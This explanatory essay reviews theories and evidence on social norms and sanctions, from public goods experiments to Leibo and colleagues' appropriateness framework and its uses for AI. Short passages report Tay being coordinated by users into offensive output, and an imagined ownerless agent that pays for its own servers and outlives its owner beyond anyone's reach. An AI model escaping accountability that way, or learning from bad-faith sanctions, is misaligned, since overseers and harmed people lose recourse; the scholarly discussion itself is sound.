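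One person can do little to change a norm. If Nadia decides that calls should be acceptable and starts making them, she adds only a few precedents to the many against calling. If other passengers rebuke her each time, everyone watching also sees more precedents for rebuking callers. Leibo and colleagues conclude that norms change only through collective action, when enough people supply the new precedents at once. A group of passengers making calls in the quiet carriage would help change the norm, but it would help more if the people around them stopped objecting.

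A norm can change quickly when many people privately dislike it but keep quiet because they expect disapproval. Each time someone stops enforcing it, the others have less disapproval to fear, so it is easier for the next person to stop.

Legislators and judges can change a law deliberately, using what Hart called secondary rules, but proverbs have no such procedure and rarely change. The railway could turn the quiet carriage into an ordinary one overnight by taking down the signs, but long-standing commuters would probably keep glaring at anyone on the phone for some time, because the old rule would still be in their weights. Leibo and colleagues expect something similar when a new law conflicts with an implicit norm. At first people obey the law only where an enforcer might see them, and otherwise keep to their old habits. After enough repetition they may obey it in private too, and come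 to think it is right.

Implicit norms can also change over generations without anyone deciding to change them. Leibo and colleagues compare a language model trained only on text from 1950 with one trained on text from 2025. The two would reflect very different ideas about how men and women should treat each other, including many that nobody had written down as rules.

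## Sanctions as information or as costs: the framework's rivals, critics and uses

In Axelrod's simulation a punishment takes 9 points from the offender, and in the village that burns its grain a fine takes 2 sacks. In both cases, only the loss matters to the offender. Rational-choice theories, which assume that people pick the option they expect to value most, also generally treat a sanction as a change in payoffs that makes a tempting act no longer worthwhile. In the appropriateness framework, a sanction is a symbol, such as a remark or a frown, that enters an actor's context and changes what that actor is likely to do next. The actor can be the offender, a witness, or someone who hears about it a year later.

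Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who complains about the prime minister to a friend, without the prime minister ever hearing it. A rational-choice theorist can explain part of what the friend learns. If she is an ambitious politician, she learns what could lose her votes, which is information about a future cost. The appropriateness framework and the cost view therefore both allow sanctions to inform people, but they disagree about whether the information has to concern something the hearer might gain or lose. The cost view has more difficulty explaining why a friend who will never hold office would start condemning the same conduct in other leaders.

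### Where the predictions part

Suppose answering the phone at her seat in the quiet carriage is worth £5 to Nadia, and the railway catches one caller in ten. She answers if the penalty is £40, because she expects to lose only £4, but walks to the end of the carriage if it is £200, because she expects to lose £20. On the cost view, it makes no difference whether the railway calls the £200 a fine or a service charge, but on the information view it could make a large difference, because she would learn only from a fine that passengers ought not to take calls there.

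Other cases separate the two views in the same way:

| Case | Result that would favour the cost view | Result that would favour the information view |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia overhears a complaint about a caller who has already left the train | She makes fewer calls only where someone might catch or criticise her | She makes fewer calls even where nobody could |
| The railway takes £200 from a caller's account and tells nobody else | The caller stops, whatever the letter about the payment says | The caller's response depends mainly on whether the letter expresses disapproval |
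| A stranger rebukes a caller in front of everyone, then gets off | Hardly anybody changes, since the rebuke took nothing from the caller | The caller and the witnesses all make fewer calls |
| The railway starts charging £5 for each call | Calls become less common | Calls become more common, because paying seems to make them acceptable |

Parents in a well-known study seem to have read a day-care centre's fine for late collection as a price of this kind.

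None of these results would settle the matter if theorists could adjust their theories afterwards. A rational-choice theorist can count embarrassment as a cost, and then the stranger's rebuke is no longer a small penalty. A defender of the appropriateness framework can say that the caller remembers how much it hurt to lose £200. A fair test would have both sides commit to predictions first, then vary the money and the disapproval separately. Some callers would lose £200 as a penalty for disturbing others, some would lose £200 as a service charge, and some would only be reproached. Both the money and the reproach would probably have some effect, so the test should measure how large each effect is and whether it extends to onlookers.

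### Is pattern completion simpler?

Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives such as profit, status and political influence, but they claim that pattern completion explains these responses as well, and more simply.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* first shows how pattern completion could imitate a reward-maximiser. Suppose an actor's context states that the goal of a game is to score as many points as possible, describes the state of play and asks what the player does next. A powerful enough network will output the highest-scoring move, without a built-in drive to maximise or a utility function (a list of what each outcome is worth to the actor). The paper concludes that the theory without a utility function is simpler, since both theories need a network that supplies common sense.

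This saves less work than it seems to, because somebody still has to write the sentence about scoring points, and that sentence specifies what the player wants, just as the utility function did. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that both approaches are general enough to fit all the facts, and that pattern completion has no immediately obvious role for dopamine, a brain chemical that reward theories link to learning.

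The argument is stronger about where preferences come from. Someone who grew up with rock music and remembers enjoying concerts may conclude that she is the kind of person who likes rock, and so play more of it. A standard utility function has to take her taste for rock as given. Some reward theories add a slow process that shapes tastes and a fast one that acts on them, and the 2024 paper compares these additions to the epicycles Ptolemy used to rescue his astronomy. On the forum LessWrong, Leibo rejected a commenter's view that values are free parameters in rational behaviour, replying that conventions, norms and institutions cause them.

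How simple a theory is also depends on what it has to explain. The public goods game needs only a few numbers to show why two punishers deter a free rider and one does not, and anyone can change one to see what happens. A pre-trained network might give the right answer, but its assumptions are spread over billions of weights that nobody chose individually or can easily inspect. Its training text probably also includes descriptions of public goods experiments, so it might repeat their results without explaining them. Most chatbots have also been trained further with reinforcement learning, so a researcher who uses one to model people still relies on rewards.

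### Can anything count against it?

The framework is flexible enough that it could fit almost anything Nadia did in the quiet carriage. If she obeys the sign, a supporter can say that she retrieved the rule from memory, and if she ignores it, that perhaps she retrieved a memory of other people answering their phones. The 2024 paper adds that people weigh appropriateness against other considerations, such as the expense of returning a generous gift, and that the network determines which prevails.

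Rational choice has the same weakness, because a theorist can always invent a preference that makes an act worthwhile. Researchers can test either theory if they fix the details in advance. For the appropriateness framework, this means choosing a network, writing down the actor's memories and recording the prediction before observing what people do.

The 2026 paper's best real-life example does not provide such a test. Hadza hunters in Tanzania make excellent bows, but many explain their designs by saying that this is the Hadza way, and expert makers misunderstand some of the trade-offs. Leibo and colleagues say this is what one would expect of people who follow cultural knowledge, but would be puzzling in rational agents with an accurate model of the world. But a rational hunter might also copy a proven design, since a failed experiment could leave his family without meat.

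In a discussion on LessWrong, Leibo admitted that it was not clear how his theory could model the effects of fetal alcohol syndrome on emotional regulation. He added that these effects are hard to model with rational-actor theory too, and that the only way to judge theories is by their usefulness. This is a reasonable standard for choosing a tool, but it makes it harder to say what observation would show that the theory was wrong. It also allows people to use both theories, for example by using payoffs to set a fine and pattern completion to predict how passengers will interpret it.

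The framework defines norms by sanctions and says that convention determines what counts as a sanction. This is not strictly circular, because a convention depends on precedent, and precedent does not require a norm. In practice, though, it can be hard to recognise a sanction without already knowing the norm. A visitor who sees a glare in the quiet carriage can do so if she has seen people glare at queue-jumpers elsewhere. The 2024 paper makes this more plausible by suggesting that more people share the signs of disapproval than share any particular norm. But this does not explain how anyone recognised the first glare as a sanction, when there was no precedent.

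The framework explains little about that first glare. Leibo and colleagues begin with adults who already have a culture, and acknowledge that this explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it. They call the approach "society-first", in contrast to theories that build up from individuals. This is a sensible way to study how a commuter learns the rules of a new railway. But it weakens the framework's claim to be simpler, because Boyd and Richerson's model is meant to explain how punishment can survive among people who have no prior norm of punishing, while in the framework the knowledge of such a norm comes from the network's training.

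### Teaching machines by approval and disapproval

If sanctions are information, an AI system could learn a community's norms from the way its members already praise and correct one another. The 2024 paper bases its proposals on this idea and argues against building one assistant for every setting, because an assistant that has to be acceptable everywhere will sound like a corporate helpline. An assistant for comedy writers may need to swear, while one for a kindergarten teacher must not, even if both run on equally capable models.

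The paper proposes that a company supply a base model with safety and legal safeguards, and that communities and app developers then adapt their own copies. They could add rules to the instructions the model receives with every request, which would work like explicit norms. They could also change the model's weights by training it further on their own examples, which would work more like implicit norms. Leibo told LessWrong readers that the aim went beyond making chatbots polite. He argued that behaviour that doesn't suit its context will do more harm as people give AI systems more authority to make decisions.

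A model that serves a whole forum is a public good, because every member benefits when one of them takes the trouble to correct it. Members may therefore leave the correcting to others, which is second-order free riding again. The 2024 paper expresses the hope that people will correct the model partly to show that they belong, and that dissatisfied members will move to better-run communities. It adds that moving may be too hard for people whose friends are all in one community.

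People could sanction the model directly or sanction one another where the model can observe it. According to the paper, a button for approval or disapproval is too crude. It suggests detecting sanctions in ordinary language, along with using records of what got earlier users banned, and then using the detected signals as a reward for reinforcement learning. Doing this would turn a sanction back into a number, so the theoretical dispute may matter less in engineering than in psychology.

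Learning from sanctions also exposes a model to people who sanction in bad faith. In 2016, users coordinated to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages. The 2024 paper recommends judging whether users are trustworthy and delaying the use of a newly learned norm until it has passed safety tests.

Chatbots already sanction people by refusing requests or telling users that a remark is hurtful, and an artificial teacher would have to correct disruptive children. A companion chatbot that laughs along with extremist jokes could make them seem normal, so the paper suggests that it should mildly object. But a government could use the same ability to make every chatbot scold citizens for impoliteness, which the paper calls "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy.

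Machines might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or a network. Their norms could evolve if machines copied them imperfectly and if norms spread when they made communication easier. The paper warns that these norms could drift away from human values if people had no way to sanction the machines. According to the paper, mixed societies of people and machines are more likely than separate machine societies, because human institutions are so well established. Leibo later agreed with a LessWrong commenter that one sentence of the paper's speculation about the future doesn't really follow from the theory.

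### An agent without an owner

A sanction needs a target that people can identify. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

The paper compares this agent to a ship whose owner hides behind foreign companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and, if nobody defends it, sell it to pay the claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. The paper proposes that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software if the agent has a stable identity, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address.

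Personhood in this sense is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant or impose separately. An agent could be liable to sanctions without having a vote, which the paper calls "sanctionability without suffrage". New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, largely to recognise people's obligations to the river, whereas the law treats a ship as a person so that it can be held liable for harm.

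The comparison with ships is weaker as an account of deterrence. Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, but the imaginary agent has no owner. Seizing its money could still compensate the victims, and stopping its software would prevent further harm if no other copies existed. Whether the arrest changed anyone's conduct would depend on whether agents respond to sanctions as costs or as information. An agent designed to protect its funds might avoid acts that put them at risk, while a language-model agent might change its behaviour after reading about the case, even if its own funds were safe.

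### Living together without agreeing

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that much work on alignment relies on the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their main example is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

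The quilt in the title, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, stands for a society of communities that keep their different values. The paper argues that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold such a society together. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the procedure seems legitimate, or obey only because the state will enforce it. The paper therefore recommends that AI developers ask how people can live together instead of looking for one set of human values. It also recommends giving AI systems more information about their setting, letting communities customise them, updating them continually through sanctions, and dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

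A LessWrong commenter objected that researchers already distinguish between aligning AI with human goals and discovering an objective morality. Leibo replied that people who say this may still conflate the two when they rely on ideas such as extrapolated volition. His reply does not apply to much alignment research, which only tries to make a system do what its developer or user intends. The appropriateness framework also needs this work, because a forum that has agreed on its norms still has to get its model to follow them when nobody is checking.

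Managing conflict is also not enough if a community's norms are bad. The 2024 paper acknowledges that people once considered slavery appropriate and cites research showing that women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. It also considers an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The company that supplied the base model could forbid this, but the paper leaves open when a powerful company should overrule a community.

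The quilt paper argues that societies can defend fair procedures, and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, as ways of protecting coexistence, without claiming that these principles are timeless truths. It therefore rejects the view that "anything goes". This argument gives a society grounds to restrain a group that threatens its neighbours. It is less help to people whose oppression keeps the peace, since a slave-owning society can remain stable for generations.

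The personhood paper makes this difficulty worse by defining a right to do something as the ability to do it without being sanctioned. On that definition, a slave whom everyone would punish for escaping had no right to escape. An abolitionist could still condemn slavery, and under the theory her condemnation would be a sanction that might help create a new norm. But the slave-owner's condemnation of her would also be a sanction, so anyone choosing which of them an AI system should learn from would need a reason from outside the theory.

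## Evidence from people: laboratory games and real communities

To test whether people will pay to punish, economists can have them play the public goods game for money. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The basic payoffs matched the earlier worked example, with 20 tokens per player. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point and 30 tokens for ten points against the same player.

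Some groups stayed together, and the computer reshuffled the others after every round. Players never learned who had punished them and could not follow another player's contributions from one round to the next.

| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
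| Same four players | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players punished each other, and most heavily those who gave least. If everyone had cared only about their own tokens, and had known this about the others, nobody would have punished or contributed. In the groups that stayed together, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut their earnings for that round by about two-thirds. When players in these groups were punished after contributing less than they could, they contributed more in the next round 89% of the time.

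### Punishing someone you will not meet again

The reshuffled players could still be grouped together again without knowing it. Fehr and Gächter's longer 1999 version of the paper therefore adds a treatment in which no two players met twice, and contributions and punishment were much the same as in the reshuffled groups. They repeated this design with 240 students in 2002, and more than four in five punished somebody at least once in six rounds. If punishment led a target to contribute more, only the target's future partners could benefit, because the punisher never met the target again.

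These results are difficult to explain by reputation, esteem or signalling, since nobody could find out who had punished whom. Anger explains them better, because participants reported strong negative feelings towards free riders, especially those who gave least. But people may also punish out of habits they formed where punishing does help their reputation, and a two-hour game gives them little time to lose those habits. The design can show that people punish without expecting a gain, but not how they came to do so.

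All the punishers in these games had lost money because of the free rider. To study third-party punishment, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave one player 100 points to share with a second player, who had none. An observer with 50 points could spend some to reduce the first player's points. Almost two-thirds of observers did so when the first player shared less than half, and the less that player shared, the more they spent. In a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, up to about 60% of observers punished a player who had cheated. Victims punished much more heavily than observers.

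In *Social norms and human cooperation*, Fehr and Fischbacher conclude from such experiments that sanctions are decisive for enforcing norms and that people's motives for imposing them are largely unselfish. The experiments support the claim about motives better than the claim about how norms are enforced outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, an observer who disapproved of a stingy player could only pay to punish or do nothing. Outside it, the observer could complain to a friend or avoid the person in future, giving up much less.

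### Punishing the people who contribute

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment repeated with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Players stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In some cities, such as Zurich, players punished almost nobody except free riders. In others, antisocial punishment, which the paper defines as punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher, was about as harsh as the punishment of people who contributed less.

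| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence was weak in some of these. It made no significant difference in the other five. In cities with more antisocial punishment, students contributed less when punishment was possible (rank correlation −0.90).

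The payoffs in the public goods game make this unsurprising. In the earlier example, a free rider punished by two players got 26 tokens, while a contributor got 32. If a resentful player takes 9 tokens from anyone who contributes fully, a contributor gets only 23, and free riding is again more profitable.

Revenge seems to explain much antisocial punishment. Across the cities, players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented high contributors for making them look bad, wanted to finish ahead of everyone else, or disliked anyone who stood out. Some may even have been trying to get players who already gave a fair amount to give more.

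Antisocial punishment was harsher among students from countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument that decentralised punishment works only when people share a classification of wrongs. But the evidence is a correlation across about 15 countries, most of them represented by students from one city, and it doesn't show whether weak courts encourage revenge or result from a habit of it.

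Players in these experiments weren't told who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to take revenge on. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) told players who had punished them and let them punish in return before the round ended. In groups that changed every round, targets retaliated against a quarter of all punishments, usually with as many points as they had received. By the last round, players contributed an average of 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a control session where targets couldn't retaliate.

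These sessions were small, with 36 students in the main condition and 12 in the control. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also finds that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders when they might face retaliation, and that groups earn less than they would if nobody could punish. Most people who punish others outside the laboratory also risk retaliation. A neighbour who complains about noise, for example, usually has to go on living next door.

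### Does the group gain?

A group can contribute more and still earn less, because punishment destroys tokens. In the Zurich groups that stayed together, punishment reduced total earnings at first but raised them from the fourth round onwards, reaching a gain of about 20% in the last round. In the reshuffled groups, punishment raised earnings only in the last two rounds.

Evidence that longer games favour punishment is mixed. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes an experiment in which Gächter and his colleagues had 207 people play in groups of three for either ten rounds or fifty. Over fifty rounds, both groups and individuals did better if punishment was available, and after the early rounds the threat of it was usually enough to maintain cooperation. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players punish and retaliate much more freely over 30 rounds, and found no gain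 in earnings. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), costly punishment between two players typically failed to restore cooperation, and sometimes it set off a cycle of retaliation that ruined both.

These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* by varying 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran games in 360 conditions, arranged in pairs that were identical except that only one allowed punishment.

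Their measure of welfare is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything, with no punishment or rewards. In the first set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set, run to check the findings, welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance.

The measured effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one of the 20 settings in the second set, punishment cut welfare from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another, welfare rose from 0.63 to 0.81 with punishment. Each setting had only 8 to 12 trials, and Alsobay and colleagues estimate that a little over a third of the variation reflected real differences between settings. The setting clearly matters a good deal, but probably less than the most extreme results suggest.

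The best predictor of whether punishment would work well was whether players could talk to one another. Scrambling this feature increased the statistical model's prediction errors by 60%, over three times the increase for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. This is hard to reconcile with Gächter's result, since his players could not chat, but his longer games lasted 50 rounds, while the games in this study lasted at most 30.

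The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second set. None of them did as well as the model, and the academics' average prediction was no better than the public's. Anybody who wants to introduce peer punishment somewhere new should probably try it on a small scale first.

### A cost or a message?

A punished player in the public goods game both loses tokens and learns that somebody objects, so the basic experiment cannot distinguish the cost view of sanctions from the information view. Several experiments have tried to separate the two effects.

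In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players could punish each other every round but did not learn what they had lost until the end of the session. Contributions still held up. Players could not learn what the group disapproved of from punishments they had not seen, so the result favours the cost view, in which they contributed because they expected to lose tokens otherwise. However, the players already knew what free riding was and that others could punish it, so the result is less informative about situations where people are unsure what the norm is.

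In 2003, the economist David Masclet and his colleagues let players assign one another points that expressed disapproval but took no money. Contributions still rose, which a theory concerned only with monetary payoffs would not predict. A theory that also counts hurt feelings as a penalty could explain the result, and the experiment can't rule it out.

Losing the same number of tokens as punishment made low contributors give much more in some cities than in others. Herrmann and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In cities where punishment had less effect, people may have had less reason to give more because others also punished generosity, or they may have felt less ashamed at being punished. The data cannot show how much of the difference was due to shame.

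In the large online experiment, the number of coins a punishment removed per coin spent on it barely helped predict welfare. This may not count against the cost view, which predicts that heavier penalties deter more. A heavier penalty also destroys more coins each time someone uses it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have failed to pick up the pattern.

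The best-known evidence that a penalty can send the wrong message comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded how often parents at ten centres collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth less than three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, lateness at the six centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force.

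On the information view, the fine turned an imposition on the teachers into a service that parents could buy, and removing the fine did not restore the old feeling of obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that a rational-choice theorist could accept. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. Parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse was coming, and they remembered this after the fine was removed.

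In both explanations, parents learned something from the fine, either about their obligations or about their risks. The study doesn't show which, because it did not vary what the centres said about lateness. It also tested only a small fine, and parents facing one of 200 shekels would probably have come on time however they interpreted it.

*Punish and Voice* (2013), by the cognitive scientist Giulia Andrighetto and her colleagues, came closer to separating the two views. It compared groups whose members could punish, groups whose members could send messages about how people ought to contribute, and groups whose members could do both. Groups that could do both cooperated more and more steadily than the others, and they wasted less on punishment. So neither view seems sufficient alone, at least in this game. A message tells a player why she lost tokens and how to avoid losing more. Without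 it, she might mistake the punishment for spite.

Talking may also limit revenge. In a 2016 experiment with counter-punishment, Andrighetto and colleagues gave each player a fixed number so that players could track one another's behaviour. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more than those that could not, whether or not players could retaliate. Counter-punishment did not lower cooperation, although it had in Nikiforakis's experiment, where players could not track one another over time. Players may find it harder to dismiss punishment as malice when they can see that the punisher has always contributed fully.

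### Cattle, pastures and raids

Field studies can show which sanctions people use when they have a choice, although they cannot vary one feature at a time. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, about cattle that stray onto other people's land. Ranchers were legally liable for the damage in some parts of the county and mostly not in others. In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson reports that people largely ignored this difference and often misunderstood it. They thought a good neighbour keeps his cattle in, wherever he lives.

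If a rancher's animals got out, the neighbour would usually telephone him and perhaps look after them for a few days without asking for money. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of such favours. If the rancher did nothing about his fences, the neighbour complained about him to others. After that he might threaten the cattle or harm them, but people rarely hired lawyers. The early steps took very little effort, and a telephone call could work just by telling the rancher that his cattle were out.

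Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, found a similar progression in communities that share pastures, forests or irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to have graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for people who kept offending or did serious damage.

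A small fine can do little to deter somebody who stands to gain more by breaking the rule. Ostrom thought it worked as a reminder and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a bad year may otherwise be a loyal member, and a severe penalty could turn him against the arrangement. This supports the information view for first offences and the cost view for stubborn offenders.

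Some of these communities also dealt with second-order free riding by paying the people who enforced the rules. In Törbel, a Swiss village that limited how many cows each family could send to the alpine pasture, the official who caught offenders kept half of the fines. Ostrom's cases show that such arrangements can last a long time, but they are weaker evidence that sanctions were the reason, because the successful communities also had clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions and easy ways to settle disputes.

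All of these communities were fairly small. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied a larger one, the Turkana, who herd livestock in Kenya and number about half a million. For a study published in 2011, they asked Turkana men about cattle raids on neighbouring peoples. The raiding parties averaged several hundred warriors, many of whom were unrelated and did not normally deal with one another. Warriors ran a serious risk of being killed, and some deserted or hung back, like the gunner in Ullmann-Margalit's example who leaves his post.

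The Turkana had no officials to deal with these men. Members of the community first discussed what a man had done, and if they decided he had behaved badly, his age-mates might whip him or make him give up an animal. Mathew and Boyd relied on people's memories of raids, and they could not observe what would have happened without the punishments. But they show that decentralised punishment can occur in groups far too large for everyone to know everyone else, and that people can punish collectively rather than as lone volunteers.

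The norms also benefited the Turkana as a whole, at the expense of the people they raided. Group-selection models of punishment predict roughly this kind of norm.

### Courts without police

In other cases, a court or assembly decided who had done wrong and left most of the punishment to private people. Medieval Iceland, from about 930 to 1262, had courts and a national assembly but no king, army or police. An official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the law from memory each year. The winner of a case had to collect the compensation himself, with any supporters he could find. If the loser refused to pay, the court could declare him an outlaw, whom nobody was allowed to shelter and anyone could kill.

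Declaring someone an outlaw addressed the problem of revenge that Nikiforakis later produced in the laboratory. A killing normally gave the victim's family a claim to compensation or a reason for a feud, but killing an outlaw did not. Kelsen noted that a sanction can be the same act as a crime, and Icelanders needed a public decision to tell them apart. Feuds continued under this system, which ended after a few powerful families took control of most of the country and fought one another for decades.

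Among merchants, the main sanction was refusing to trade. The economic historian Avner Greif studied letters from the Maghribis, Jewish traders who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. When one trader accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement in 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with the agent. Greif argued that the traders shared news of cheats and boycotted them together, much as Anna and Ben do in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

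The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later disputed this, arguing that the letters contain few clear cases of a collective boycott and that the traders also used courts. Greif defended his reading. The scarce evidence of boycotts is hard to interpret, because boycotts would be rare if the threat of one deterred cheating, but also if there was no such threat.

Ancient Athens had large public courts but no public prosecutor and hardly any police. Any citizen could prosecute an offence against the community before a jury of several hundred ordinary men, and the winner of a private suit generally had to collect his own award. Hadfield and Weingast, writing with the political scientist Federica Carugati, treat Athens as a real example of the kind of order they had modelled. Athenian law also addressed the danger of dishonest accusations, which their model leaves out. A prosecutor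 in a public case who won less than a fifth of the votes usually had to pay 1,000 drachmas.

Iceland and Athens are good evidence that a legal order can work without a large police force. But historians can't test what would have happened in Athens without its juries, and the surviving records cover disputes that reached a court much more fully than those that neighbours settled quietly.

### Guala's objection

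Hardly anyone in these communities acted like the students in Zurich, who each decided alone to pay to punish a stranger. In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala based a well-known criticism of the experiments on this difference. He accepted that they reveal something about people's motives but denied that they show how communities sustain cooperation, since he found little evidence from anthropology or history that individuals outside the laboratory often make serious sacrifices to punish free riders. People in small societies mostly gossip, make fun of offenders, avoid them or move away. When they do something more drastic, they tend to agree on it first, which spreads the burden and makes revenge less likely.

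An obvious reply to Guala's article is that punishment may be rare because the threat of it works. In the Zurich experiment, too, free riders needed less punishment as they learned to contribute. The reply is fair, but it means that the rarity of punishment is not evidence for either side. To decide between them, researchers have to look at what happens after somebody breaks a norm.

The Turkana raids are such a case, and they partly support both sides. People do punish deserters, sometimes severely, so severe punishment also happens outside the laboratory. But they punish together and after discussion, as Guala would expect. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had already changed their models in this direction in 2010. In the changed models, punishers first signal that they are willing to act, and they go ahead only if enough others are willing too.

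To see whether individuals would punish strangers for breaking norms, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors drop litter or stand on the walking side of the escalator in the main underground station in Athens. Only a minority of bystanders objected, and they were less likely to object to littering, although more people knew the norm against it. In a survey, people said they worried about how the offender might react.

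Fehr and Gächter mention that during the 1979 oil crisis, American drivers got into fist fights with people who pushed in at petrol stations, and one queue-jumper was shot dead. The attackers could expect to gain little from this. But a few violent incidents cannot show that such punishment kept the queues in order, since most drivers may have waited simply because everyone else did.

The British miners' strike of 1984 is a better example of how a community punishes. Fehr and Gächter cite a historian's account of how mining towns treated those who supported the breakaway union. People boycotted shops and cinemas, expelled the supporters from football teams and bands, and made them sing alone in chapel. Fehr and Gächter think the motives were the same as in their experiment. The anger may have been the same, but refusing to sing with somebody takes little effort, and it is much easier when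 the rest of the choir refuses too.

Guala's criticism therefore seems right about the form punishment usually takes, but it does not undermine the evidence that people are willing to punish. The criticism also matters for the information view, because gossip and ridicule take nothing directly from the offender, though they may lead to material losses later, as they do for a rancher whose neighbours stop helping him.

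### Which sanctions do people approve of?

People also have norms about how to enforce norms. In a 2021 study, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked 22,863 people in 57 countries to rate how appropriate it would be to confront, avoid, gossip about or otherwise respond to someone who took more than their share of a common resource or behaved oddly in public. In every country, the less appropriate people found the behavior, the more appropriate they thought it was to sanction it.

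People in different countries disagreed about which kinds of sanction were appropriate. Where people thought physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they tended to think gossip more appropriate. Each country's views were fairly consistent across different offences. Many participants were students, so the samples were not representative, and people do not always do what they rate as appropriate in a questionnaire.

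The results fit Leibo and colleagues' claim that convention determines how people sanction. They also complicate the idea of a metanorm, since many people in this survey might disapprove of someone who punished an offender but did so in the wrong way. In a country where people prefer to gossip, a visitor who counted only open confrontations would miss much of the enforcement.

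## Simulations with programmed and reinforcement-learning agents

People who play public goods games in a laboratory already have years of experience with praise, blame and norms such as queueing. Simulated agents can start with no such experience, and a researcher can change one rule and run the same society again. However, the researcher has to decide everything the agents can do, including what counts as a sanction and what an agent gains or loses by imposing one.

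### Rules written by the designer

Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems look for ways to govern groups of programs whose interests may conflict. In many of these systems, the designer writes the norms. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes two ways to enforce them: stopping forbidden actions, or applying rewards and penalties. An online auction, for example, could reject every bid that arrives after the deadline, or accept late bids and charge a fee. Rejecting late bids makes the rule impossible to break, so nobody has to disapprove. If the auction charges a fee, bidders can still break the rule, and the system has to detect when they do.

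In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016), Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues argued that researchers in this field had studied norms well but neglected sanctions. For them, a sanction is any favourable or unfavourable response to someone who has met or broken an expectation. They also classify sanctions and describe a process for applying them, using trade in renewable energy as their example. If a household promises its neighbours 5 kilowatt-hours of solar power and delivers 3, the neighbours' programs might charge a penalty, warn other buyers, or overlook the shortfall because the day was cloudy. These programs have more options than Axelrod's agents had, but the designer still decides how a warning affects the program that receives it.

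### What trivial rules reveal

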